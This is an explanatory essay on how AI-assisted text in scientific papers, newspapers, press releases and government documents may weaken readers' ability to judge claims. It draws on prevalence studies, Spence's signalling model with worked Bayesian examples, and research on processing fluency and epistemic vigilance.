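# How AI-written reports, papers and teaching material can weaken people's ability to judge the claims in them

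## What readers use to judge a claim, and where AI-written text now appears

Large language models are programs that learn to produce prose from very large collections of text. OpenAI released one of them, ChatGPT, to the public on 30 November 2022. Since then, scientists, companies, newspapers and government offices have used such systems to draft, translate, shorten and polish what they publish. "AI-assisted text" means any text that an AI system drafted, rewrote or substantially edited, even if a person then revised it. Much of this text is harmless, and some of it is an improvement, especially for people who have to publish in a second language. But people who read and write a lot of it may get worse at telling a well-supported claim from a poorly supported one.

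### What a reader goes by

Most readers cannot check most claims. A patient reading a leaflet about a blood-pressure drug will not rerun the trial, and the doctor who provided the leaflet may never have read the trial report. Readers instead rely on cues, which are features of a text or its origin that they use to judge a claim without checking it directly. A reference means that somebody could look the claim up, even if this reader never will. A stated margin of error suggests that the author measured something and has some idea how accurate the measurement is. People take careful writing as a sign of careful work. A named author has a reputation to lose, and journal review means that a few outsiders read the text before publication. None of these cues proves that a claim is true. They help most when they are harder to produce for someone who has not done the work, an idea known as costly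 signalling.

The named author is the cue that AI assistance disturbs most directly. Srivastava (2025), in *Large Language Models Threaten Language's Epistemic and Communicative Foundations*, argues that readers have always assumed a thinking person behind a text, someone they could criticise or hold responsible, and that model output can pass for such a person's work. Srivastava proposes to measure the resulting doubt as "authorship entropy". Give each possible author *a* of a text *T* (a person, one of several models, unknown) a probability P(a|T). The entropy is then

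H(A|T) = −Σ P(a|T) log P(a|T)

With logarithms to base 2, the formula gives zero when the reader is certain who wrote the text, and one bit when the writer is equally likely to be a person or a single model. The result depends on the accuracy of the probabilities used, and some of those would have to come from AI detectors, which make many mistakes.

### What one sentence can lose

Behind the cues lie what can be called evaluative relationships: how a claim stands to its evidence, to the confidence stated for it, to the person answerable for it, and to rival claims. An invented example shows all four. Suppose a trial report contains this sentence:

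"In 212 adults with mild hypertension, drug X lowered systolic pressure by 4 mmHg (95% interval 1 to 7) over 12 weeks."

Systolic pressure is the higher of the two numbers in a blood-pressure reading, mmHg is the unit, and the interval is the range of effects that fits the data reasonably well. Now a summary turns the sentence into:

"Drug X lowers blood pressure."

The short sentence does not contradict the long one, but it leaves out that the trial had 212 people, that their hypertension was mild, and that the trial stopped after 12 weeks. It also changes "lowered", which reports what happened in one trial, to "lowers", which presents the effect as a general property of the drug, for anyone and for any length of time. Stating a finding more broadly than the study supports is called overgeneralization.

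The short sentence also leaves out how uncertain the result is. An interval from 1 to 7 includes effects too small to matter to a patient, but "Drug X lowers blood pressure" is stated as certain. The long sentence names nobody, but it reports a particular measurement, so a reader could find whoever made it and ask for the data. The short sentence can't be traced to anyone in particular. A reader can also compare 4 mmHg over 12 weeks with a rival drug's 9 mmHg, or with another trial that found no effect, but not if the reader is told only that both drugs "lower blood pressure".

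Flattening means reducing the visible differences in these relationships, either between claims within one text or between texts. Headline writers flattened claims long before computers could, so an AI system that does this is noteworthy only if it does so more often, or less visibly, than the people it replaces.

### Three separate losses

The damage could happen within a single text, when a model's summary or edit removes qualifications, as in the drug example. It could also affect comparisons between texts, because if every manuscript can get the same polish, a careless study looks like a careful one, even where each sentence in both is accurate. Readers themselves could also change. People who have AI do their summarising, drafting and checking get less practice at all three, which may weaken their independent judgment, meaning their ability to assess a claim on its evidence without AI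 help.

These losses are independent, though they are easy to confuse. A model that preserved every number and every hedge (a word or clause that limits how strongly or widely a claim is asserted) would still make weak papers read like strong ones. A student could lose practice at judging claims while using an assistant whose summaries are flawless. An experiment in which summaries drop qualifications and a study of students' skills therefore measure different things, and neither is evidence about the other. A count of AI-assisted text isn't evidence for any of the losses, and only indicates how much they would matter if they are real.

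### How much of the scientific literature

In the newest estimate for biomedicine, 89% of papers and 68% of abstracts showed signs of AI assistance in December 2025 (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026, *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*). The estimate is based on word frequencies in about 1.2 million open-access papers.

After 2022 certain words of style, such as "delve", "pivotal" and "underscore", spread through papers on every subject. Take one such marker word and let *q* be the share of documents that contain it today. Let *h* be the share that would contain it if nobody used a model, which the researchers get by fitting a straight line to 2018–2022 and extending it. Let *m* be the share among AI-assisted documents, and β the fraction of documents that are AI-assisted. Then

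q = (1 − β)h + βm, and so β = (q − h)/(m − h).

Nobody can observe *m*, the share of AI-assisted abstracts that contain a given word, but it cannot exceed 1. The AI-assisted share of all abstracts, β, must therefore be at least (q − h)/(1 − h), where q is the share of abstracts that contain the word and h is the share expected without AI. In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts against an expected 33%, so at least 0.17/0.67, or about 25%, were AI-assisted. Counting abstracts that contain any of a large set of marker words raises this minimum. When the set is large enough that nearly every AI-assisted document contains at least one of the words, Holzwarth and colleagues use the minimum as their estimate of β.

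This method is less reliable on whole papers, because a long document has more chances to contain any given word and papers have been getting longer. Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, applied the same calculation to astronomy papers using words unrelated to AI use, such as "galaxy" and "redshift". It gave 51%, slightly more than the 47% for the real marker words, so it was picking up something other than AI use. This does not refute the biomedical figure, which comes from a different literature, but it is a good reason to rely more on results for passages of fixed length. In random 255-word passages from December 2025, Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of AI assistance in 68% of those from discussion sections, 32% of those from methods sections, and 40% of those from anywhere in the paper. Even if the 89% is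 accurate, then, it means only that about nine in ten papers had AI assistance somewhere in the text.

Saad and Ting avoid the length problem by counting marker words per token (roughly, per word). They learn the human rate from papers written before 2020, and the assisted rate from 392 papers whose authors disclosed that they had used a model. They estimate that 20% of astronomy papers were model-assisted in 2024, 54% in 2025 and 87% in the first half of 2026. The 2025 figure has a statistical range of 46 to 62%, but it varies more with the assumptions behind it. Since November 2022, nobody has been able to observe how often people would write "comprehensive" if ChatGPT didn't exist. Depending on what one assumes about that rate, the 2025 figure goes as high as 80%, and it never falls below 36% in any of the variants they tried.

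The definition of assistance here is broad. It includes using a chatbot to fix the grammar in one section, and almost all the disclosures give grammar, clarity or language editing as the purpose. This is broader than "substantially edited", so neither headline percentage is the share of papers that AI wrote. Only 0.81% of the 2025 papers disclosed AI use, which is about one disclosure for every 66 papers with a trace of it.

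*Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a model had changed 22.5% of sentences in computer science abstracts from September 2024 beyond basic spelling and grammar. This much-quoted figure is out of date, and it is a narrower measure. The group, which also applied its method to peer reviews, had a model produce its own versions of scientific text, then estimated which mix of human and model word frequencies best matched the published papers. On test mixtures of known composition, the estimates were off by less than 3.5 percentage points. The results depend on which model and prompts produced the comparison text, and Holzwarth and colleagues point to two studies of this type that estimated 35% and 18% for the same computer science abstracts from early 2024. For a later figure across fields, they cite a study by Kyle Siler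 that puts full papers from four large publishers at 57% in 2025, and they think even that is too low. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) reports a similar shift in engineering, with marker words 81.8% above their earlier trend across 229 journals and ordinary control words below theirs.

### Judging one text at a time

Word-frequency methods describe a whole literature and cannot show whether a particular paper is AI-assisted. Classifiers, which are programs that score a single document on how closely it resembles model output, can help with that, and they usually give lower numbers. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) applied both methods to abstracts from 2025 and got 26.9% from the shift in word frequencies and 18.8% from classifying the abstracts one by one.

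The gap can be far wider. In *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026), a classifier flagged only 2.7% of 7,251 medical articles published since January 2022, partly because that period starts before ChatGPT existed. But the classifier also flagged only six of the fifteen articles that carried a statement that the authors had used a language model. That sample is tiny, but it is the most direct illustration of how light editing by a model escapes detection. When a person writes the sentences and a model tidies them, most of the word choice and sentence structure is still the person's, so a classifier has little evidence of the model's involvement.

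Authors can also hide their use of AI. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) notes that a writer can tell the model to avoid certain words or replace them afterwards, though it is harder to add the words that models underuse and still sound natural. Use of "delve" has been falling since 2024, after it became widely known as a sign of AI writing. According to Saad and Ting, AI-assisted astronomy papers used marker words at 3.5 times the normal rate in 2023 but only 1.5 times by 2026, so estimates based on a fixed word list will show AI use falling while it grows. Word counts can also overestimate AI use, because people who read a lot of model prose may pick up its vocabulary without using a chatbot to write.

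Most recent counts of AI-written text outside science rely on a single commercial detector, Pangram. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025), the best-known audit of American newspapers, has co-authors from the company that makes it. That deserves some suspicion, but false alarms cannot explain the audit's result. The company reports that Pangram wrongly flags about 0.001% of human-written news, and an outside test by Jabarian and Imas put its false-alarm rate at 0.08%. Even at the higher rate, the 186,507 articles in the audit would yield about 150 mistaken flags, and the detector flagged roughly 17,000. How much AI-written text Pangram misses is much less well known.

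### News, press releases and official documents

Those 17,000 articles are 9.1% of what Russell and colleagues collected from 1,528 newspapers in the summer of 2025. A little over half were classified as fully AI-generated and the rest as mixed, and there is no way to tell what the AI system did in a mixed article. Smaller papers had a higher share of flagged articles, with 9.3% at papers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% at papers above that. The researchers checked 200 flagged articles by hand and found seven that disclosed AI use. At the top papers, the opinion pages are more affected than the rest of the paper. beSpacific's *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (2026) reports a count by the news site Semafor, which ran a month of guest columns from the *Wall Street Journal*, *Washington Post* and *New York Times* through Pangram. Of the 310 columns, 10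 scored as at least 80% AI and another 40 as partly AI.

Organizations began using AI to write press releases early. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied their population-level method to corporate releases and found that 24% of the text on one distribution service, Newswire, was AI-generated or AI-modified by December 2023. On the larger PRNewswire, the share was 16%. In United Nations press releases, it rose from 3.1% in early 2023 to 13.7% in the third quarter of 2024. Most of these shares levelled off after 2023. This could be because everyone inclined to use a chatbot was already using one, or because newer models write prose that is harder to detect, but the data cannot show which. James Zou, a co-author, says in Open Forum's *Prompt for press release* that the figures are probably a lower bound,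 because the method cannot reliably detect AI-generated text that people have edited heavily.

The change seems to have come later in the US Congress. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) counts em dashes, which chatbots use heavily, in 146,239 congressional press releases and finds that the rate was flat through 2024 and rose in 2025. Punctuation alone is weak evidence, but the finding fits with The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026), which reports that lawmakers and their staff now use chatbots to write speeches and news releases and to draft amendments. In Japan, a classifier flagged possible AI use in 19.2% of the abstracts for publicly funded research projects in fiscal 2026, up from almost none in 2022, according to *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects* (2026).

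Formal government documents contain much less AI-written text. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026), a pilot study partly funded by Pangram, measured AI-generated text in about 3,000 documents from ten American and Chinese government-related sources. By early 2026, the average document was 5% AI-generated for American sources and 7% for Chinese sources, though both estimates are highly uncertain. The average reached 10% for the US Army's journal *Military Review* and 13% for China's internet regulator. Documents from the Federal Register, where US agencies publish their rules, showed no sign of AI text. Neither did news from the White House science office, though its 2026 sample was only five documents.

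The pattern is similar across the web as a whole. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) used an open version of Pangram's detector. They found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages collected in July 2026, and on more than a third of the pages published since ChatGPT's release. Other estimates for new material go as high as 49.9%, a figure from the marketing firm Graphite. Search Engine Journal attributes most of the difference to what each study sampled, and notes that all of them rely on Pangram in some form. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI authorship on only about 1% of pages on .gov and .edu sites. Some of those are probably false positives, since the same detector flagged about 1% of .com pages in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The domain figures also include old pages,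 which lowers them. The .edu figure is the closest of these counts to a measure of teaching material, but it is a poor proxy because worksheets, slides and lecture notes are mostly behind course logins that web crawlers can't get past.

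## Theory: why text that takes no effort tells the reader less

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked out when a costly signal is informative for an employer who cannot see how productive an applicant is until well after hiring. The employer can see other things about the applicant, which Spence calls indices if the applicant cannot change them, such as age, and signals if the applicant can change them at a cost, such as education.

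### When a signal separates the capable from the rest

Spence's example has two kinds of worker, worth 1 and 2 to the employer, and education makes neither kind more productive. A quantity *y* of education costs the less productive worker *y* and the more productive worker *y*/2, counting time and strain as well as money. The employer believes that anyone with at least *y*\* units is worth 2 and anyone with fewer is worth 1, and pays accordingly. Pay rises only at *y*\*, so each worker gets either no education or exactly *y*\*.

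Reaching *y*\* raises the wage by 1. The less productive worker would have to pay *y*\* for that raise, and declines if *y*\* is more than 1. The more productive worker pays *y*\*/2, and accepts if *y*\* is less than 2. For any threshold with

1 < y\* < 2

the workers therefore sort themselves, and the employer's belief turns out to be correct. If the cost per unit is a₁ for the less productive worker and a₂ for the more productive one, the condition becomes

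a₂y\* < 1 < a₁y\*, or equivalently 1/a₁ < y\* < 1/a₂.

The benefit of sending the signal (here 1) has to be greater than the effort it takes capable people and less than the effort it takes everyone else.

To apply this to writing, let *y* be the care visible in a text, and let the benefit be that readers take the text seriously. An author who did the work and understands it can describe it clearly with little trouble, while a confused author has to struggle or pay someone to do it. An AI system that writes clear prose on request reduces a₁, the difficulty for the confused author. If a₂ stays at 0.5 and a₁ falls from 1 to 0.6, the range of thresholds that separates the two kinds of author shrinks from between 1 and 2 to between about 1.67 and 2. When a₁ reaches 0.5, the range is empty, and no standard of prose can separate them.

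AI also reduces the effort of writing for competent authors. If effort per unit fell tenfold for both groups, to 0.1 and 0.05, any threshold between 10 and 20 would still separate them, so readers could ask for more. But a paper cannot be ten times as clear as a clear paper. Spence makes a related point about education that is available only in amounts of one unit or three: one unit fails to set the productive worker apart, and three cost that worker more than the raise is worth. A signal works only if some level within the range is attainable, and for prose there may no longer be one.

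Polish can remain compulsory after it stops being useful as a signal. Spence describes a stable outcome in which every worker acquires education level *y*\* because the employer assumes that anyone with less education is less productive. Workers then need that education to get the better wage, but the employer can't use it to distinguish between them. Similarly, a journal that rejects clumsy English could end up with uniformly polished submissions that it can't tell apart by their polish.

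Spence makes clear that signalling can leave everyone worse off. When the two kinds of worker are equally common and nobody signals, everyone earns 1.5. With signalling, the productive worker nets 2 − *y*\*/2, which is below 1.5 because *y*\* is above 1, and the other worker gets 1. Scientists likewise spend hours polishing sentences. AI saves authors many of those hours, but readers lose a cue.

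The same logic applies to intentions, values and knowledge as well as ability. In *Undermining Mental Proof*, Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2024) call any observable act that certifies something unobservable in a person's mind a "mental proof". They argue that by making such acts easy, AI can make it harder for people who don't trust each other to cooperate.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 30% of papers in some field are sound, and that careful prose appears in 80% of the sound papers and 20% of the unsound ones. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after a piece of evidence comes in, yields

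P(sound | careful prose) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24/0.38 ≈ 63%.

Careful prose has roughly doubled the chance that the paper is sound. Now suppose AI raises the two shares to 95% and 90%:

P(sound | careful prose) = (0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.285/0.915 ≈ 31%.

A reader who ignored the prose entirely would have said 30%. The same calculation for 1,000 papers looks like this:

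| | Sound papers | Unsound papers | Chance that such a paper is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful prose, before AI | 240 | 140 | 63% |
| Careless prose, before AI | 60 | 560 | 10% |
| Careful prose, with AI | 285 | 630 | 31% |
| Careless prose, with AI | 15 | 70 | 18% |

The strength of the cue depends on the ratio between the two shares, which falls from 4 to about 1.06, and not on how common careful prose is overall. If AI had raised the share among sound papers to 95% but left the share among unsound papers at 20%, careful prose would have become more informative.

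The example also assumes that AI changes only the prose. If the same tools helped authors find their mistakes, the share of sound papers would rise. If it reached 40%, a carefully written paper would have a 41% chance of being sound, up from 31%. The reader would still learn almost nothing about the paper's soundness from its prose.

Bayes' rule gives the right answer here only if the reader knows that the shares have changed. A reader who still trusts careful prose as much as before would expect about 578 of the 915 carefully written papers to be sound, but only 285 are. The employers in Spence's model correct such mistakes because they see how each hire turns out. Readers seldom find out which papers were wrong, so they have less to learn from. *Blissful (A)Ignorance (2025)* reports that people still form overly positive impressions of others from written messages, even though AI writing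 tools are widely used. That finding concerns impressions of people, not judgments of scientific claims, but it is a reason to doubt that readers adjust quickly.

### Why authors who never used AI lose the signal too

In the example, the figure for an author who writes every word unaided still drops from 63% to 31%, because the reader sees only the prose. She could add a note saying that she used no AI, but anyone can write such a note, so it wouldn't help readers tell her apart from authors who did use AI.

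Two studies of Freelancer.com, an online marketplace where workers bid for short jobs, come close to a direct test. In April 2023 the company gave members on its more expensive plans a button that writes a cover letter matched to the job description. Employers could not see who had used it. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) analysed 5.8 million bids and measured how closely each letter's keywords matched the job post. Before the button was introduced, letters that matched more closely tended to get more callbacks. Afterwards that link weakened by 52% overall, by 70% for letters written with the button and by 36% for the others.

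The 36% figure probably overstates what honest authors lost. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month before the button appeared, so a chatbot may also have written some of the letters in that group. Still, employers gave less weight to tailoring across the whole pool of applicants, and the change was larger among employers who had hired on the site before.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on the same site and found that the signal itself had failed, so employers had not simply become suspicious of one that still worked. Before language models spread, a proposal one standard deviation better tailored to the job improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as bidding $26 less, where bids ran from $30 to $250. Workers who wrote better-tailored proposals were also more likely to complete the job. After language models spread, tailoring no longer predicted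 completion.

It is less clear how much this harms decisions. Galdin and Silbert built a Spence-style model of the earlier market and simulated it without written signals. Employers in the simulation hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. But in the real market, Cui and colleagues found no visible change in the share of jobs that employers filled or that workers completed. Employers had started to rely more on workers' past records, and the link between those records and callbacks grew by 22%. Completion rates are a crude measure, though, and may hide a decline in quality. Galdin and Silbert also estimate that visible characteristics, including reputation, explain only about 3% of the variation in ability, which would make them a poor replacement for written signals. Kusumegi and colleagues have tested the writing signal on scientific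 manuscripts, where readers usually have no star rating to use instead.

### What writing does besides inform the reader

Costly signalling treats the work of writing as effort that authors make to be believed. In *Generative AI & Two Forms of Decoupling*, Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour (2026) think this leaves out much of what people value in that work. They use "decoupling" to mean producing a text without the human activity it used to require. Their opening example is from 2022, when fans of Bob Dylan who had paid $599 for hand-signed books discovered that a machine had made the signatures. The publisher gave refunds even though the signatures looked right.

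They distinguish three functions that producing a text can serve. First, it can be evidence about the author, as when an essay shows what a student knows. Second, it can build a skill or force deliberation, because a student learns by struggling with the argument and a judge who must write out reasons has to think of them first. Third, it can be part of what gives the text its status. A will is valid only if someone makes it by the prescribed procedure, and an apology that the offender had no part in composing is arguably not an apology, whatever its wording.

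These losses affect different people, who notice them at different times. When a text stops being good evidence, the people who have to judge it, such as teachers grading essays or editors reviewing submissions, notice almost immediately. Even texts written without AI become weaker evidence, because the tools are available and readers can't safely assume they weren't used.

When writing stops forming skill, the writer loses, and beginners lose most. Nothing looks wrong at first. The cost shows years later and spreads to other people, for example when a field has too few scholars who can spot a mistake in peer review. (Whether students who skip the writing do in fact learn less is a matter for studies of learning, and the framework itself supplies no evidence on it.)

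Recipients bear the loss of status, and they typically discover it only when they learn how the text was produced, as Dylan's fans did. People whom the text displaces bear it too. Even if a model predicted perfectly what a citizen would have written to a government agency, the citizen would not have taken part in the decision.

### The reasons that agencies give to courts

One text often serves several of these functions at once, and people can rely on it without agreeing on which one justifies the effort. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour's main example comes from American administrative law. Judges who review a federal regulation usually lack the expertise to judge the policy, so they examine the agency's explanation of it instead, a practice lawyers call "hard look" review. In 1992 an appeals court struck down workplace exposure limits for 428 air contaminants because the Occupational Safety and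 Health Administration had not explained the risk from each one. The court required a detailed analysis for each contaminant, even though it conceded that the agency lacked the resources to do all 428.

Defenders of hard look review say that having to write such explanations makes an agency deliberate. Stephenson (2006), in *A Costly Signaling Theory of Hard Look Review*, offers a different justification, which holds even if judges understand none of the science. Judges can see how long, detailed and polished an explanation is and infer roughly how much effort it took. An agency would not put that much effort into a rule it cared little about. If courts and agencies tend to want similar things, the agency's strong support for the rule is a reason to uphold it.

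In Spence's model, the signal is harder for some people to produce than for others. In Stephenson's, the benefit varies instead, but text that takes little effort causes the same failure. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agency values one rule at 10 and another at 3, and that writing an acceptable explanation takes effort equivalent to 5 on the same scale. The agency will defend only the rule it values at 10. If AI reduces the effort to 1, the agency will defend both, and the judge can no longer tell which rule it values more.

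When explanations took months of work, a court could require them without deciding whether their purpose was to make officials think a rule through or to signal how much the agency wanted it, because the work did both. Explanations do neither when an agency can generate 428 polished analyses in a week, and any replacement will probably do only one. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour call this "second-order decoupling", where a shortcut separates functions that used to come together and exposes a disagreement that nobody previously had to settle. For example, a court could look at how much political capital the agency has spent on the regulation, which would signal how much it wants the rule but wouldn't require any official to think it through.

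This account assumes that agencies were deliberating before AI, which critics quoted by Stephenson doubt. They argue that agency lawyers have long assembled the record after the decision, to satisfy judges, and that the expense has made it harder for agencies to regulate at all. If they are right, AI takes a signal away from courts without reducing agencies' deliberation, and it saves agencies a good deal of pointless work.

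### Which functions institutions will restore

Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour expect institutions to restore reliable evidence first. Teachers, employers, editors and judges have to keep making decisions, so they urgently need a solution when text stops working as evidence, and they usually have the authority to change the rules. The people who lose practice or standing are scattered, often junior, and may not know they have lost anything. Once evaluators can do their job again, the institution is likely to consider the problem solved.

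They also expect some institutions to redefine the practice so that nothing seems to be missing. Hospitals are introducing AI systems that write up doctors' notes, which makes sense if a note is only a record. But trainees also use the writing to pull scattered findings together and commit to an assessment. A journal that can't tell how much of a paper came from a model might likewise stop asking and decide that only the paper's contribution matters.

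The replacement of essays by oral exams is a useful and fairly hard test of the first prediction. A judge has no duty to train the agency, but a teacher is responsible for what students learn as well as for grading them, so teachers should be the evaluators most likely to protect the formative function. Yet Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour cite press reports of colleges turning to oral exams. These exams restore the evidence, because ten minutes of questions can show whether a student understands an argument, but they don't make the student build one over several pages, find that the third step fails, and rewrite it.

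That fits the prediction but doesn't confirm it. Preparing for an oral exam also teaches something, possibly more than writing a hurried essay does. Colleges can also choose other replacements, such as supervised essays, which keep at least some of the composing. To test the prediction, someone would have to count how many colleges chose each replacement, then check whether those that adopted oral exams also assign less writing. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour offer examples and an argument, but no such count. One of their examples points the other way. A recent proposal in mathematics would award doctorates for demonstrated expertise even when AI produced the results. It would keep supervised training and the oral defence but drop the idea that the thesis is the candidate's own achievement. Formation survives there, perhaps because mathematicians themselves run the institution and many of them care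 about it. More than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, have asked in a signed statement whether a growing supply of solutions will sustain the training that finding them used to provide, and few first-year students could get their concerns heard in the same way.

### When imitations of judgment circulate

Readers who can't rely on the prose can look for a certificate instead, such as a journal's acceptance or a university's degree. Lovén (2026), in *AI-augmented science and the new institutional scarcities*, argues that AI weakens these too, because it makes judgment easy to counterfeit. In Lovén's account, a model that drafts a peer review is predicting what a competent judge would write, and the result looks like an assessment although nothing has been checked. Lovén is replying to economists, who have often said that AI makes prediction easy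 and leaves human judgment scarce. Journals, universities and funders exist to certify judgment. If reviews can be counterfeit, an accepted paper may not have had a competent reader, so outsiders learn less from its acceptance.

Careless certifiers reduce trust in careful ones, much as authors who use AI reduce trust in those who don't. Lovén treats trust in certificates as a shared resource that bad certification pollutes, because each accepted paper that visibly fails to reproduce makes people trust all certificates less. The proposed remedy is to certify something harder to imitate. For example, a journal could state that it had rerun a paper's computations, separately from its opinion on whether the paper is interesting.

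Lovén presents no measurements, and the historical cases in the article are mixed. When researchers checked one journal issue's articles bearing an "open data" badge, only one in fourteen reproduced fully, so a certificate can become unreliable even without AI. Credit-rating agencies took money from the firms they rated and still produced informative ratings for three decades, because their reputations depended on it. They failed badly after regulators guaranteed demand for ratings regardless of accuracy and financial products became complex enough for issuers to shop around for a favorable rating. This suggests that a certifier can stay reliable despite a bad incentive as long as it loses customers when it is wrong. Scientists often need publications in particular journals for jobs and grants, so journals may be less likely to lose them over errors.

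### Judging the output alone

Some people will argue that only the quality of the text matters. In their view, who wrote a proof has no bearing on whether it is valid, and a clear, accurate leaflet serves a patient equally well if a machine produced it in seconds. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour call this the output-oriented account and accept part of it. They agree that practices can change, and that anyone who claims a loss has to explain why the old activity still matters once an automated alternative exists.

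The objection is largely correct about evidence for readers who can check the text. A mathematician who has verified a proof no longer needs the author's effort as a cue. But if we tell everyone else to judge the output, we are asking them to do what they relied on the author's effort to avoid. Automated checking may reduce this problem. Lovén thinks software can largely handle narrow checks, such as whether the numbers agree, the citations are real and the code does what the paper claims, but leaves people the harder question of whether a study's design supports its conclusion.

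Even perfect checking would address only the evidence. A student who hands in a flawless essay written by a model gets no practice, which was the main reason for assigning the essay. The output-oriented account works for a patient leaflet, whose only purpose is to inform, but not for an exercise, because nobody needed the text itself.

### Fairness to people writing in a second language

The old signal also put people at a disadvantage for reasons other than bad work. A capable scientist writing in her third language may need as much effort to write polished English as an incompetent native speaker does. In Spence's example, her cost would be 1 per unit instead of one half. It would then not be worth her while to reach any threshold that separates capable people from incompetent ones, so readers would class her with the incompetent. Spence also shows that equally able groups can face unequal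 burdens even when their costs are identical. If employers happen to expect 1.1 units of education from men and 1.9 from women, both expectations can remain self-confirming indefinitely, and capable women need more education to show the same ability.

The earlier example, with its invented figures, shows how much such a scientist could gain. Before AI, a reader would give her sound but clumsily written paper a 10% chance of being sound. With AI polish, that rises to 31%. For an equally sound paper by a fluent author, it falls from 63% to 31%. Readers now treat the two papers alike, as they should have all along. Anyone who wants to ban AI assistance to restore the old signal has to explain why the scientist's paper should go back to 10%.

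But readers treat unsound papers the same way, and they will look for something else to judge by. Whether the gain lasts depends on what they choose. On Freelancer.com, employers turned to workers' past records, and Cui and colleagues note that this may favour established workers over newcomers. If readers of science turned to famous names and universities, little-known authors who had just got past the language barrier could face another one. A fairer signal would be easy to produce for people who had done the work, whatever their English, and hard for anyone else. Data and code that let anyone rerun the analysis come close. They also cost money, and Lovén expects the costs of that kind of verification to fall hardest on poorly funded institutions and on the Global South, unless funders share them.

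## Theory: how fluent prose can take the place of checking

A reader who can't tell how much work went into a text can still check its claims. Nobody has time to check them all, so what prompts a reader to check one claim and not another matters a lot.

### The checks people already make

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, argue that people could not safely learn from each other without some defence against mistakes and lies, which they call epistemic vigilance. Part of it is judging whether the speaker knows the truth and wants to share it. The rest is judging whether the claim fits what the listener already believes. Vigilance doesn't require distrust, since someone can believe most of what a colleague tells her and still notice when he says something odd. She then has to reject the claim or change her mind, and her choice depends partly on how much she trusts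 him.

Readers need relevant knowledge to check a claim's content. If they have it, checking takes little extra effort, because understanding the claim already brings related beliefs to mind. Suppose a leaflet states that drug X lowers systolic pressure by 40 mmHg. A nurse would question the figure, because a single drug rarely lowers pressure that much. A patient has nothing to compare the figure with and has to judge it by its source.

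AI-assisted text makes it harder both to judge a source and to notice mistakes. Spence's signalling model implies that readers can infer less about a source from fluent prose once anyone can produce it. Language models also learn from what people have written, so their mistakes tend to resemble things a person might write and are less likely to strike a reader as odd. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators judged answers from several models over three rounds. The errors shifted from wrong facts and unstable reasoning to distortions of meaning, which were hidden by fluent prose and plausible-looking citations.

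### Ease of reading as a sign of truth

Processing fluency is how easily a person takes in information. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. People judged the easily read statements true more often, although the colour had no bearing on whether they were true.

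Judging a claim by its fluency is often reasonable. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) note in their review of this research, *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, that fluency in everyday conversation tends to go with familiarity, honesty and competence. Confidence also makes people seem more believable. Jurors in a mock trial found confident witnesses more credible, and in a later experiment people believed a confident eyewitness over a cautious one until they learned from experience to discount misplaced confidence.

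These findings suggest that uniformly fluent text will get fewer checks. An invented example shows how, and what the prediction assumes. A reader meets 100 claims, 20 of them wrong. Rough prose accompanies 14 of the wrong claims and 16 of the correct ones, so a roughly written claim has a 47% chance of being wrong (14/30) and a smoothly written one a 9% chance (6/70). Believing a wrong claim costs her 10 and a check costs 1, so a check is worthwhile when

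10 × P(wrong) > 1.

She therefore checks the 30 rough claims and catches 14 of the 20 errors.

Now an AI system polishes all 100. If she still assumes that a smooth claim has a 9% chance of being wrong, she checks nothing and misses all 20 errors. If she realises that the chance is now 20%, she should check all 100, which catches every error but takes more than three times the work. If she has time for only 30 checks, she has to choose them at random and will catch about six errors instead of 14. Readers check less only if they fail to adjust, but even those who adjust can no longer use the prose to tell where errors are more likely.

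Some readers may adjust to fluent prose without noticing. Dechêne and colleagues (2009), in *Mix Me a List*, found that repeated statements, which are easier to process, seemed truer than new ones when people saw both kinds together, but not when a list held only one kind. If ease counts only by contrast, people who read nothing but smooth prose will stop finding it especially believable. It is also doubtful that difficulty makes people think harder, and the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that ease increases belief. Alter and colleagues reported in 2007 that students did better on trick questions printed in a hard-to-read font, but the effect disappeared when Meyer and colleagues (2015) pooled that result with many attempts to repeat it.

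Hedges may also mislead a reader who looks for them instead of rough patches. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) separates markers of genuine grounding from "performed" ones, which display hesitancy without that grounding. Performed markers had a density of 0.114 in model text, compared with 0.057 in text by human experts and 0.058 in text by other people. A reader who takes hesitant wording as a sign that the author weighed the evidence would give the model too much credit.

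### Epistemia

Quattrociocchi and colleagues think the problem is more basic than a misleading cue. They use "epistemia" for a condition in which plausible language replaces evaluation, so that a person feels she knows an answer without having judged anything. They contrast chatbots with search engines, whose users have to open several documents and decide which to believe. A chatbot gives one finished answer, which may hide disagreements between the sources.

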